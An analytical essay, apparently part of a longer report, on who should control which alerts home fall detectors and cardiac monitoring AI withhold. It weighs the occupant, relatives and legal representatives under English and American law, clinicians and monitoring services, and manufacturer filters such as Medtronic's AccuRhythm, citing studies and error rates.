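A person who sends an ambulance away decides during the emergency, when she knows how much her hip hurts and a paramedic can tell her what might be wrong with it. An occupant who turns off alerts in March knows nothing about the fall she will have in November. Defenders of her choice can reply that she may know rather well what her falls are like, since most of those who fell in Fleming and Brayne's study did so at least twice in the year. She can also keep her button and her phone, so she has refused only the automatic call. This reply is good for the kinds of falls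 she has had before, but weak for a first stroke.

An unconscious person cannot change her mind, and clinicians normally treat her without asking. San Mateo's crews rely on implied consent, the assumption that a reasonable person would agree to life-saving care. A clear refusal beforehand would undermine that assumption. Schloendorff was unconscious when the surgeons operated, and the court still treated the operation as a wrong because she had forbidden it. But her case was not an emergency, and she had refused that particular operation shortly before it took place. A person who taps a switch in an app has probably thought much less about the decision, and may only have wanted to stop her phone from ringing.

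The strongest version of the occupant's case would separate "do not call anyone if I can answer and say no" from "do not call anyone even if I don't answer". An occupant could make the first choice with an ordinary setting. The second needs something closer to the conversation a paramedic would have with her, and it raises the question of advance instructions, which matter most when the occupant has lost the capacity to decide.

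Visitors and co-residents have not agreed to have alerts withheld. If a woman tells a wall radar not to call an ambulance, and her brother collapses while she is out, the radar will treat his fall as hers. Her right to decide about her own body gives her no authority over his. A guest who has never noticed the radar is no worse off than in a house without one, but the arrangement can leave a husband worse off if he thinks the radar covers them both and has stopped carrying his phone. A watch avoids most of this problem because it monitors only its wearer. Room sensors could return to calling for help whenever someone else is at home, but some are designed to do the opposite, on the assumption that the second person will help. One review found no studies that explicitly addressed older people's responsible use of voice assistants in their social surroundings, including shared homes.

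An occupant's refusal to send an alert can also burden relatives and responders. A daughter may find her mother after a night on the floor and then have to care for her through a longer recovery. But medicine doesn't normally let relatives overrule a competent adult for that reason, and there seems to be little reason to treat a fall detector differently. Refusals can also save other people trouble. In a review cited in *The Biomechanics of Healthy Older Adults*, between 11% and 56% of older people who called an ambulance after a fall did not need to go to hospital.

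An occupant has a much stronger claim to have her system withhold more alerts than to have it call the emergency services more often, because the burden on others limits what she can demand. Her right to refuse help doesn't entitle her to receive it on any terms. If she wanted an ambulance for every 2% chance of a fall, she would be taking up the crew's time as well as her own.

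## The case for family or a legal representative when the occupant cannot decide

An occupant can refuse an alert because she understands what she is refusing. After a stroke, or with advanced dementia, she may no longer understand, and someone else has to choose the settings for her fall detector. A close relative is the obvious candidate. A daughter knows what her mother used to want and can often tell an odd habit from a warning sign. Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, interviewed staff and families in three English council areas. One relative doubted that any monitoring hub could know her mother as she did. Her mother had once gone out in the afternoon, which would look normal in the sensor data but was so unusual for her that it called for an emergency response.

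A relative's right to decide for the occupant depends on whether she can still decide for herself and, if she can't, on whom she or the law has chosen, not on how well the relative knows her.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

Under UK Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to make a particular decision at the time. She must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that she can, and others must first try every practicable way of helping her, such as simple language or pictures. They can't treat her as incapable merely because her choice is unwise. She needs to retain the information only briefly, so a woman who has forgotten by supper that she discussed her fall detector at lunch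 may still have made a valid choice about it.

The 84-year-old with the radar sensor might be unable to manage her savings but able to say that she wants her daughter called first. She might also choose sensible settings one afternoon and then, at 3 a.m. with a fever, be too confused to say whether she needs help. The Act covers temporary impairments as well as permanent ones. A note in an app that she "has dementia" therefore isn't enough to determine who should decide.

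No fall detector can assess capacity, and even people find it hard to assess over an intercom. The presumption of capacity gave the operator who spoke to Mr YZ a reason to take him at his word, but it did not justify ending the questions.

### Who gets authority in England and Wales

Being next of kin does not by itself give a relative authority to decide for the occupant. While she still has capacity, the occupant can appoint an attorney through a lasting power of attorney. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, distinguishes health and welfare attorneys, who decide about matters such as daily routine and medical care, from property and financial affairs attorneys, who deal with matters such as bills and benefits. Alert settings would probably fall under health and welfare. According to *Health and care lasting power of attorney key features*, a health and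 care power takes effect only after registration with a public office, and only for decisions that the occupant can't make herself. If she appointed nobody, the Court of Protection can make a decision for her or appoint a deputy to make it.

| Who | What they may decide | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant with capacity | Her own alert settings | Other people's rights and resources |
| Relative who pays for the device or holds the login | Nothing on that basis | May still give reasonable care, as described below |
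| Property and financial affairs attorney | Whether to spend her money on a device | No authority over her care |
| Health and welfare attorney | Care decisions she can't make | Her best interests; no refusal of life-sustaining treatment unless the document expressly allows it |
| Deputy | Decisions the court assigns | Her best interests; can never refuse life-sustaining treatment or overrule an attorney acting within their authority |
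| Court of Protection | Care and property decisions she can't make | Her best interests |

An attorney with no express power to refuse life-sustaining treatment could produce the same result as a refusal by setting the system never to call an ambulance. If the occupant then had a heart attack alone, no doctor would have the chance to object. Such an attorney should probably not be able to switch off emergency calls altogether, although choosing a longer delay or a different first contact seems well within the role.

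A son who pays the subscription or holds the login controls the system without having legal authority over his mother's care. If she has capacity, he needs her agreement to change the settings. If she lacks it, the Act gives him some protection as her carer. He is generally no more liable than if she had consented, provided he takes reasonable steps to check her capacity and reasonably believes that she lacks it and that what he does is in her best interests. He remains liable for negligence. So a son can install a fall detector for a mother with advanced dementia without first going to court, but he can't use this protection to override a decision that her attorney has properly made.

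The Act's main code of practice dates from 2007 and, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the government has never updated it.

### How American law differs

Americans can also name someone to make health care decisions for them, usually without registering the document with a public office. A bigger difference from England and Wales is that if they haven't named anyone, laws in most states let a relative act as a default surrogate, typically the spouse first, followed by adult children, parents and siblings. Some states put close friends at the end of the list, and states differ on what happens when several children disagree. In England and Wales, by contrast, two people appointed as attorneys must agree on every decision unless the document says otherwise.

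A default list of surrogates saves time in a hospital, where a doctor needs a decision and can ask for one. It fits home monitoring less well, because nobody checks the list when a son uses an app to lengthen the delay before an alert. It is also unclear whether an alert setting counts as a health care decision under the laws that create these lists.

### What she would have chosen and what is best for her

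A representative can try to choose what the occupant would have chosen, an approach called substituted judgement, or what is now best for her. Many American states put her known wishes first and turn to her best interests when nobody knows what she wanted. England and Wales use a best interests test, but it overlaps with substituted judgement because the person deciding must consider her past and present feelings, her beliefs and values, and especially anything relevant that she wrote while she had capacity. They must also consult her carers and anyone she has named, where practicable and appropriate.

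They can still lead to different settings. A woman who always hated hospitals, and told her children so, now has dementia and falls often, usually without injury. Her son thinks she would have wanted the system to call him and a neighbour, but never an ambulance. Her daughter replies that their mother was complaining about hospital wards and never imagined lying on the floor with a broken hip. The daughter is surely right about a broken hip, and the son may well be right about the other falls. A system that called the family first, and an ambulance if their mother was still on the floor some minutes later, would respect most of both views.

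The Act also requires the person deciding to consider whether a less restrictive option would work equally well. If a motion sensor would detect a fall in the bathroom, a camera there is hard to justify.

*Toward better technology for social health in dementia*, a 2026 review, recommends a stricter rule, that nobody should monitor a person with dementia without her consent. That is a good rule while she can consent, but taken literally it would deny a fall detector to people with the most severe dementia. The Canadian family who held back because their mother could not actively consent were being careful, but a decision in her best interests might have served her better than no system.

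### Whose side the system should take

In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024), Mai Lee Chang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used illustrated storyboards of possible futures to ask older people whom an AI agent should work for in an older person's care as memory declines. Participants expected the agent's loyalty to shift over time from the older person towards her caregivers, and imagined it coming to make decisions as they would.

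This seems to support gradually giving the family control of alerts, but the group's next study complicates that conclusion. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a caregiver. In one scene, a man with memory loss tries to leave the house, and a bot locks the door and messages his wife.

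Healthy participants wanted to control the agent themselves, and caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible. People with memory problems were more willing to let the agent take an active part, but they wanted it to speak up for them. The researchers inferred that these participants feared relatives might not know their wishes or act on them. One 70-year-old woman wanted the agent to be "part of your legal paperwork" so that it could help carry out her end-of-life wishes. In England and Wales, a welfare attorney must be an adult human, so the agent could not be hers, but she could ask her attorney to consult its records.

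The studies recorded reactions to imagined situations. In the second study, everyone was well enough to consent, and only one participant had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, so the results provide little evidence about what people with advanced dementia want.

For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older adults who reported cognitive decline, each with one caregiver, three times over about three weeks. Many of the older adults hid from their adult children how much help they were getting. An 86-year-old woman in a power wheelchair left her front door unlocked so that neighbours and friends could come in and help her dress. She kept this from her son because she wanted to stay independent of him.

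If the woman's fall detector alerted her son first, he could learn what she had worked to hide. If he later became her representative, he might choose the settings without knowing who looked after her. In five of the ten pairs the caregiver was a friend or neighbour, who would come last on an American list of surrogates or not appear on it. The English duty to consult carers would cover the neighbours, but the son can only consult people he knows about. The sample was small, made up of lower-income Americans, and included nobody with a formal diagnosis of dementia, so the same secrecy may be less common elsewhere.

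### Instructions recorded in advance

Relatives may not know what the occupant wants, so she can leave an advance instruction, which records her choice while she has capacity so that others can follow it after she loses it. People already do this for medical treatment. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to monitoring with a web application called Let's Talk Tech.

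A person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner work through the decision aid together, without professional help. It covers location trackers, activity sensors, web cameras and companion robots. The pair read what each technology does and its main risks and benefits, then discuss how they feel about it. The person with dementia records whether she wants it, doesn't want it, or wants it only on certain conditions, along with any alternatives she would prefer. The pair can edit the summary later.

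*Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that care partners knew the person's preferences better after the pilot and felt readier to make decisions about technology. Of the 33 pairs who enrolled, 29 finished, and more than 90% of participants found the information balanced. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions twice. It is striking that the pairs still had something to learn, since nearly all were married couples living together.

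Adult children may know less than spouses do. Berridge and colleagues cite a study of people who received meals at home, in which parents and adult children disagreed about when to use location trackers, sensors and cameras. The children underestimated how well their parents could understand the technology, and most expected to involve them only minimally. Berridge and Turner (2024), in *“Let's Talk Tech” in the Algorithmic Age*, call it a widespread misperception that people with mild to moderate dementia can't take part in such decisions or don't want to.

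People may have only a short time in which to record an instruction. Many of the healthy participants in the storyboard study didn't want a support agent yet, and some worried that getting a fall detector would make them more likely to fall. People who wait until they need such a system may no longer be able to weigh the choice. The best time to record an instruction is probably during mild memory loss, when the problem has become real but the person can still decide.

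Let's Talk Tech is mostly about which devices to use. An instruction about withheld alerts would need more detail but could still be short: "If I fall and can talk sensibly, ring my daughter. If she doesn't answer, ring Joan next door. If I don't answer or I'm not making sense, call an ambulance, whatever I said about hospitals." The last sentence would help a representative most, because it covers cases where the occupant's words are no longer a good guide.

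Such an instruction would probably not be legally binding in England and Wales. Under the Act, an adult can make a binding advance decision to refuse a specified treatment. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must sign a witnessed document stating that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk. An alert is not a treatment, so her instruction would more likely count as a written statement of her wishes, which a representative must consider but need not follow.

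Letting a representative set aside earlier instructions has some advantages. Someone who wrote "no cameras" may later be content with one, and someone who asked the system to call strangers for help may now be terrified of them. Instructions can also go out of date, since a woman who approved of motion sensors in 2022 had probably never thought about a robot that follows her around. But if a representative can set aside any instruction that seems inconvenient, there is little point in writing one. A reasonable compromise would be for the representative to follow the instruction unless the occupant's present distress, or a risk she clearly hadn't foreseen, gives a strong reason not to, and to record any such reason.

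Other people also need to be able to find the instruction, because an ambulance crew can't use a summary stored on a husband's laptop. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) write in *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* that participants in earlier research wanted to share their reports with their wider care networks.

### Do-not-resuscitate orders

A do-not-resuscitate order doesn't settle whether a home AI system should withhold alerts, though a family might think it does. The order tells clinicians not to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation if the person's heart or breathing stops. It doesn't refuse pain relief or treatment for a broken hip, a stroke or an infection, all of which the person could be denied if an alert is withheld. Most people lying on the floor after a fall have a heartbeat, so the order has no bearing on whether they should get help.

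The hard case is a watch that calls emergency services when it detects no pulse. The call is meant to bring the resuscitation that the wearer has refused, so she could reasonably switch off this feature. But the watch may misread her pulse, and she may need an ambulance if she has only fainted. If she leaves the feature on, her representative should make sure the ambulance crew can quickly see her do-not-resuscitate order. The representative shouldn't treat that order as permission to turn off fall detection too.

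### When relatives choose badly

Relatives have their own interests in the settings. A wife in the second Carnegie Mellon study said that alerts about her husband's unsafe driving would stress her, but that she also didn't want him to hurt himself or anyone else. A tired caregiver can easily convince herself that fewer alerts would be better for the person she cares for. Wanting fewer alerts isn't always selfish, because that person depends on her staying well. But if she needs to sleep, it is usually better to send the alerts to someone else, such as a monitoring service, than to stop them.

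A further conflict arises because the representative judges when her own power begins. A health and welfare attorney can act once she reasonably believes that the occupant lacks capacity. The occupant can revoke the power while she has capacity, and the Court of Protection can rule on whether she does. These safeguards protect against an attorney who takes over too early, but few people would go to court over a 90-second delay.

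Abuse is a more serious problem. An abusive first contact can keep an injury quiet, and if that contact is also the representative, he can choose settings that alert nobody else. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, some people interviewed about emotion-recognition technology for dementia care feared that caregivers would use it to exercise power over the person with dementia. The Court of Protection can remove a deputy who acts against the occupant's interests, or forbid someone to have contact with her, but somebody has to notice the abuse and bring the case. Most relatives are trying to help, so it would make more sense to stop any representative from making himself the only recipient of alerts than to exclude all relatives.

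Relatives often want more monitoring than the occupant does. Lariviere, Poland and colleagues (2021), in *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia*, spent 208 hours observing ten people with dementia and their caregivers in England. One woman with severe dementia tore out the cable of her bed sensor, and her son then bought a camera system to watch the rooms where she lived. A daughter in Wherton and colleagues' study had also installed cameras. She had told her mother about them but didn't think her mother understood, and said her mother "would be mortified if she knew".

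Extra alerts can change how people live. In KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera*, Clara Berridge, who led the work on Let's Talk Tech, describes a woman who stopped falling asleep in her recliner because the system would falsely warn her family. Another person hurried in the bathroom for fear of setting off an alert, which can increase the risk of a fall. A representative acting in the occupant's best interests should count these effects. If the occupant tears out a cable, the representative should treat that as evidence of what she wants now. Her objection may not be decisive if the sensor is the only thing keeping her safe, but it is a reason to look for an alternative she would tolerate.

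Relatives may want fewer alerts than the occupant wanted when she could still decide, perhaps because of the ambulance bill or because they fear that a hospital stay will end in a care home. If she had asked for an ambulance whenever she couldn't get up, her representative should need a much stronger reason to override that request than to decline a camera, because the harm from a missed emergency may be permanent.

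Even a devoted relative can be wrong about what is happening in the house. Lariviere and colleagues describe a woman who lived in a different county from her father, followed his movements on an app, and was reassured that he often got up from his chair. During a visit, the researcher saw the dog jump onto the couch in front of the sensor and asked whether she might have been monitoring the dog. She began to wonder how often her father really got up. KFF Health News reports that it was the dog as though she had established this, but the researchers describe only a strong suspicion.

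If it was the dog, the app could have shown a normal day while her father lay on the floor. A professional reading the same data would probably have made the same mistake, so the risk doesn't favour a monitoring centre over a daughter, but it does give whoever chooses the settings a reason to keep visiting. Reassurance from a device can make visits less likely. Another man in the study used to see his father, who had moderate dementia, on at least one day each weekend, partly to check that he had eaten. Once his father had a fall detector, the son phoned to ask instead.

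## The case for clinicians and monitoring services

Relatives can know an occupant's habits well without knowing which events are dangerous for her, because that depends on her illnesses and medicines. A knock on the head that would only bruise one woman can cause a serious bleed in another who takes blood thinners. According to this view, the clinicians who treat the occupant, and monitoring staff who follow their instructions, are trained to make such judgements, so they should choose what a home system withholds and change the settings as her health changes.

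### One device, two settings

An implantable loop recorder is a small device under the skin that records heart rhythm and sends suspicious episodes to a clinic. Some people get one after an unexplained stroke, and others after unexplained fainting. The *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023), the international document behind the Heart Rhythm Society's guidance, advises clinics to treat the two groups differently.

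After a stroke, the clinic is looking for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause another stroke. The recorder should therefore be as sensitive as possible, even if that means more false alarms. After fainting, extra sensitivity may be unhelpful. The clinic needs the patient to mark the moment right after a faint, so that staff can see what her heart was doing. In the alert threshold formula, a missed episode is much worse for the stroke patient, because finding it could lead to preventive treatment. A manufacturer that chose one setting for everybody would get it wrong for one of the groups.

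The same applies to switching alerts off. A clinic can reasonably stop atrial fibrillation alerts for a patient who has had the condition for years, if another alert wouldn't change her treatment. For someone with no history of it, that alert may be the most useful one the device sends. Clinics also have many findings to sort through. Ferrick and colleagues cite a study in which 66.7% of transmissions showed something abnormal, while the rate of critical events was 4.1%.

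### The hospital rule

American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission already have to decide who may change or turn off clinical alarms. The Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, require each hospital to identify its most important alarm signals, considering the views of its medical staff, past incidents, the risk if nobody responds, and whether a signal merely adds to alarm fatigue (NPG.01.05.01). The hospital must then have written policies on who may set alarm parameters (the limits that trigger an alarm), who may change them, and who may set them to "off". The policies must also cover when staff may disable an alarm and how they check that each one has the right settings and works.

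The goal doesn't require these people to be doctors, so a hospital could presumably name senior nurses for some alarms and technicians for others, as long as it names somebody. A separate goal on urgent test results requires hospitals to define which results are critical, who reports them to whom and how quickly, and to check whether the reports arrive on time. Much the same issues arise when a home system chooses whom to alert and how long to wait.

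The Joint Commission wrote these goals for its hospital programme, so they don't bind a family or the maker of a watch. Home care agencies may have their own duties under other rules. But a household could still borrow the idea by writing down who may set, change and switch off each alert. That would be an improvement for the 84-year-old with the radar sensor if the delay is just whatever her son picked when he first opened the app.

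### How heart clinics divide the work

The international statement goes further than the hospital rule by specifying who should do each task. A clinician with suitable credentials reviews each heart implant alert before anyone switches off the alert, and if the problem is new to the clinic, the clinician first needs more information about the patient. Staff without certification may do the first sorting, but a certified professional should make the final interpretation.

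Manufacturers train clinic staff, keep the system running and advise on settings, but their representatives should not collect or sort patients' data on the clinic's behalf. Clinics may hire outside companies to review transmissions, but these companies should not make professional decisions.

That last limit is hard to maintain in practice. A company that reads the transmissions first largely determines which ones the clinician sees promptly, and Ferrick and colleagues warn that inexperienced staff there may miss an event that needs action. The alert is then withheld, although nobody gave the company authority to withhold it. The clinic's authority is also limited. Biotronik, one of the manufacturers, lets clinics rank alerts by priority but doesn't let them change certain life-threatening ones.

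This model has better evidence than most home monitoring. A pooled analysis of three randomised trials found that patients whose implants were monitored remotely lived longer than those with ordinary follow-up. This supports sending alerts to a clinic, but it doesn't show that clinics choose well when they switch alerts off. Randomised trials also give some support to tailoring alerts to the patient's condition, but the advice to switch off alerts that need no action rests on expert opinion.

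*Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, an international survey, found that 71% of the 428 people who answered the question had heard of the statement that gives this advice. Their clinics had an average of 1,742 pacemaker patients, compared with 943 at the clinics of those who had not.

### Asking the occupant first

A monitoring service that receives a fall alert usually knows very little about what happened, so its staff make a verification call to the occupant, often through a speaker in the device, before deciding whether to send an ambulance. In Hong Kong, the Senior Citizen Home Safety Association installed radar detectors in nearly 500 homes of older people living alone or as couples. HK01's *人口老化｜長者安居協會推智能偵測 長者跌倒後10秒致電確認情況* reports that a two-way call begins within 10 seconds of a detected fall. Staff ask whether the person is bleeding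 or unable to move a limb, and call an ambulance if they confirm a medical emergency.

People in six of the homes fell and could not get up, and the association says the system detected all six falls. This is encouraging, but six out of six is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. The news report does not include the number of false alarms. Only some of the people who fell needed hospital treatment, so an automatic ambulance call would have been unnecessary for the rest, although they still needed help getting up. Technicians also visited each home to decide where to put the radar. Their biggest problem was piles of belongings that blocked the signal, which no operator could have noticed from a call centre.

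Such questions might have saved Mr YZ, but he could also have answered them wrongly. It would probably have helped more if his clinical team had put a note on the operator's screen saying that his illness could hide an injury, so a single "OK" was not enough to end the call. A service also needs a rule for when a person doesn't answer, and the safest one is to send help.

Verification calls make a sensitive detector much more practical, although occupants still have to put up with the calls. In the invented example of 1,000 homes, the loose threshold produced about 40 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to resolve, the monitoring service would spend less than seven hours of staff time a day on them and pass very few to the ambulance service. The system could therefore alert the monitoring service even when the estimated probability of an emergency was low, and the monitoring service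 could call an ambulance only when the probability was much higher.

Some American states pay for a related service, called "remote support", through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Off-site staff use sensors, audio or video to assist people with disabilities in their own homes. Usually, a planning team that includes the person receiving the service approves the monitoring and agrees on a plan for who will respond. The plan gives staff authority for a particular person and purpose, whereas an ordinary alarm contract may specify little more than whom to telephone.

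### What happens when carers receive the alerts

Some of the most favourable results come from care homes. The NHS body for Lancashire and South Cumbria, in north-west England, funded 800 Nobi lamps, which detect falls and alert staff. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, reports that homes with the lamps had 23% fewer ambulance call-outs than homes without them, or about 1.5 fewer per home each month. Sending more alerts to staff was thus associated with fewer calls to the emergency services. The researchers suggest that staff could judge injuries better because they could see from images of the fall, for example, whether the resident had hit her head.

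The evaluation also gives a rare measurement of how much withholding alerts delays help. The lamps first ran in a learning mode that recorded falls without alerting anyone. Staff took an average of 11 minutes to respond during that period and just under 3 minutes once the alerts began. Without an alert, a person who fell while alone in a private home could have waited until morning for help.

The ambulance figures need some caution because the health service chose homes with many call-outs in the previous year, and unusually high numbers tend to drop by themselves. The comparison corrects for this only if the other homes started from a similarly high level. NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls*, the funder's announcement, calls the evaluation independent, but the funder's own staff helped write the evaluation. An earlier trial of cheaper radar sensors in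 the same region had gone badly, with false alarms and tired staff, so Capstick and colleagues are describing what a fairly accurate detector can do when carers use it.

A trial in Dorset, in southern England, reported larger improvements but on weaker evidence. Six care homes installed sensors that detect movement and sounds such as coughing or calls for help. The Local Government Association's *Dorset Council* describes a system that spends two weeks learning a resident's normal night and then sends alerts to carers' phones. The advice was to switch it off during the day so that daytime activity would not distort what it had learned. According to BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026), falls dropped by 49.2%, ambulance call-outs by 63.7% and hospital transfers by 79.3%.

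These figures compare the same homes before and after installation, with no control group. The homes had volunteered, and the announcement gives percentages without the underlying counts, so a few residents who fell often and then moved away could account for much of the change. Staff awareness may also have changed. Five of the six homes had positive results, so one unusual home is less likely to have produced the whole effect, but the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the alerts.

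Hospitals have had less success, even with clinicians nearby. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review, cites pooled trials and a later randomised trial in which heavy use of bed and chair alarms did not reduce falls. These alarms go off when a patient gets up, so they are meant to prevent a fall, which is harder than responding to one. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, patients monitored by the system had 17 falls and a matched group without it had 20. Six falls in the monitored group and four in the other caused significant injuries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

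The evidence from private homes matters most here, and it is disappointing. *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025) reports the Berlin study in which only about 1% of alarms were real emergencies. The staff were clearly useful as a filter, since they classed half of all alarms as accidental and another quarter as tests or technical messages. But over a year, the 180 people with the service had emergency contacts at about the same rate as 708 similar people without it. The estimated rate was 11% lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 38% lower to 28% higher. Hospital stays did not differ reliably either.

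The Berlin result doesn't rule out a benefit for the few people who had a real emergency. The study measured how often people went to hospital, and someone with a broken hip goes to hospital however quickly help arrives. Participants also made little use of the social services on offer, and the study took place during the pandemic. Still, Zoellick and colleagues give a reason not to expect the care-home results to carry over to private homes, where the person who answers an alert may be several miles away.

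### Nobody at the clinic at 3 a.m.

Heart clinics mostly work office hours, and many implants send routine data only about once a day. Nobody has tested whether an immediate response at night would help patients. A clinician with authority over alerts who isn't there to receive them could give the occupant a false sense of safety.

A defender of clinical authority can reply that setting the rules and answering the alerts are different jobs. A nurse could decide in advance that a patient on blood thinners needs an ambulance after any blow to the head, and a monitoring centre could act on that at 3 a.m. This seems right, but the instruction has to reach the monitoring centre, not just the hospital record. It also needs a review date, or the centre may keep following it after the patient stops taking the drug.

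### Blame and overload

Clinicians have their own reasons to prefer one error to another. Those who fear blame may pass on too many alerts, just as ambulance crews who fear blame may take a reluctant patient to hospital. Clinicians may also withhold too many because they receive more than they can handle. Both pressures can exist in the same clinic. Ferrick and colleagues mention worries about liability for slow responses. *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement* (Varma, 2023), written by one of the experts behind the statement, describes remote monitoring work as "often unstructured and underresourced".

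The international statement recommends adequate staffing. Timing studies suggested that 1,000 patients with heart implants need 1.61 full-time staff in the United States and 1.34 in Europe to review transmissions and see patients. After allowing for other tasks, time off and a growing share of loop recorders, which generate far more work, the experts recommended three full-time staff per 1,000 patients, or about six hours of staff time per patient per year. At the same ratio, a million people with fall detectors would need 3,000 staff. A fall detector surely needs less attention than a heart implant, but no health service is likely to find even 1,000 staff quickly.

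More staff would reduce overload but not the fear of blame. Regular reviews, which the statement also recommends, could help if they covered alerts that staff had switched off as well as those they had missed. A commercial monitoring centre also has a financial incentive to keep calls short, so whoever sets its targets for call length has some influence over which emergencies its operators discover.

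### Homes without a clinician

Most people who buy a watch or a smart speaker have no clinic monitoring it, and their doctor may not know they own one. Infor.pl's *AI aniołem stróżem seniora* describes the Home Hub, a radar device from the Boston company Cherish, which a builder of small modular houses plans to install in all of them from early 2027. Its alerts can go to a round-the-clock response centre, carers and family, but only if someone pays for a monitoring subscription. Without one, an older person could move into a house with a fall detector already in the wall and have nobody receiving its alerts.

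This objection limits the argument. Requiring a medical appointment to change a setting on a watch would be unreasonable, but clinicians could still advise people for whom a standard setting would be dangerous. For example, a stroke team might check what a patient's device does before she goes home, and a pharmacist might ask about fall detectors when dispensing blood thinners. For everyone else, the manufacturer would still choose the default unless a public rule or a professional body set one.

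### How much risk a patient may accept

Medical training helps a clinician estimate how likely a fall is to cause a bleed, but it doesn't reveal whether the patient would rather run that risk than have strangers enter their home at night. Birch and colleagues made the same point about thresholds in cancer screening. Hospital rules can more easily overlook patients' preferences, because patients usually stay a few days and have accepted a good deal of supervision in order to get better. At home, an alert setting may affect how someone lives for the rest of their life.

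Clinicians could be limited to deciding the medical part, such as whether an alert carries any new information, but even that judgement can involve the patient's values. An alert that needs no action from the clinic may still matter to a patient who wants to know each time her heart rhythm changes. The international statement partly allows for this by calling it reasonable to share the results of all transmissions with patients in whatever way they prefer. It also says patients should understand remote monitoring before they choose an implant. That may be optimistic, given a study it cites in which 95% of educational materials about implanted defibrillators were above the recommended reading level.

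The Dorset homes kept the two kinds of authority separate. Carers received the alerts, but each home first had to obtain the resident's informed consent, which the resident could withdraw at any time by turning off the sensor. A nurse who thought withdrawal unwise for a particular resident could try to persuade her and record her reasons, as San Mateo's paramedics do. If the resident lacked capacity for that decision, the nurse would need to involve her legal representative.

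## The case for the manufacturer and its AI, within tested limits

A household sees too few emergencies to know how often its system misses one. If a detector misses 1.8% of real events and the occupant has one event a year, the first miss will come, on average, after about 55 years. The manufacturer can collect thousands of events, ask experts to label them and count the errors. On this view, its software should filter out probable false alarms by default, without each household or clinic having to choose. The company's authority would cover only what it has tested, so a filter tested on one kind of event or patient should not withhold alerts about others.

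Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* compared an AI model with a team of 167 technicians on 14,606 recordings from portable heart monitors, with panels of cardiologists checking a sample of the results. The model missed critical heart rhythm problems in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. It also raised more false alarms, about 12 per 1,000 patient-days against 5. Reading recordings is a different job from deciding which ones to withhold from a clinic, but the result undermines the assumption that an alert will be handled correctly once it reaches a person.

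### How AccuRhythm AI works

Medtronic, a large maker of heart implants, already uses AI to withhold alerts from clinics. Its AccuRhythm AI works with two implanted loop recorders, the Reveal LINQ and the newer LINQ II. When a recorder detects a possible abnormal rhythm, a phone app or bedside unit sends the recording to CareLink, the company's online network. There, AccuRhythm checks episodes flagged as atrial fibrillation or as pauses (long gaps between heartbeats), which together cause about 90% of false alarms from such implants, according to Medtronic (2023). Its neural networks, trained on more than a million expert-labelled recordings, classify each episode as "false" or "true or indeterminate", and the clinic doesn't see the false ones.

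*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lists the episodes that skip the filter: those that coincide with symptoms, atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour, infrequent pauses, and pauses that the implant records under certain settings.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the filter for the LINQ II in June 2021 and for the Reveal LINQ in 2023 (FDA, 2023). This kind of clearance means that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which for the Reveal LINQ was the LINQ II with the same filter. In its test summary, which appears in Innolitics' *Reveal LINQ Insertable Cardiac Monitor, LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor*, Medtronic says that all results met or exceeded its criteria, but it gives neither the criteria nor the results. The FDA cleared a similar filter from Abbott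 in September 2025, and according to the file for that filter, which Innolitics also reproduces, it keeps 97.3% of real atrial fibrillation episodes and 99.2% of real pauses.

### What losing 1.8% of real alerts means

Medtronic reports that its filter on the Reveal LINQ removes 89.5% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and keeps 98.2% of real ones, so 18 of every 1,000 real atrial fibrillation alerts never reach the clinic. For pauses, it removes 78.4% of false alerts and keeps 99.9% of real ones. In *LINQ II insertable cardiac monitor*, Medtronic warns that the system may wrongly judge a real episode to be false and suppress it.

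The value of this tradeoff depends on how many alerts are false without the filter. *Monitoring of Remotely Reprogrammable Implantable Loop Recorders* (2024) gives a historical false-alert rate of about 75% for loop recorders. If that rate held for atrial fibrillation alerts, 250 of every 1,000 would be real. The filter would remove about 671 of the 750 false alerts and four or five of the real ones, raising the share of real alerts from 25% to 76%.

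The filter removes about 150 false alarms for every real alert lost. By the threshold formula, it is worthwhile on average only if losing a real alert is less than 150 times as bad as reviewing a false one. Studies of clinic work estimate that a needless review takes about 11.3 minutes, so the clinic saves roughly 28 hours of staff time for each real alert it loses.

Staff who had to read all 1,000 alerts would probably overlook some real ones too. If overload made them miss more than 1.8%, patients would be better off with the filter. This seems quite likely in a badly overloaded clinic and less likely in a well-staffed one.

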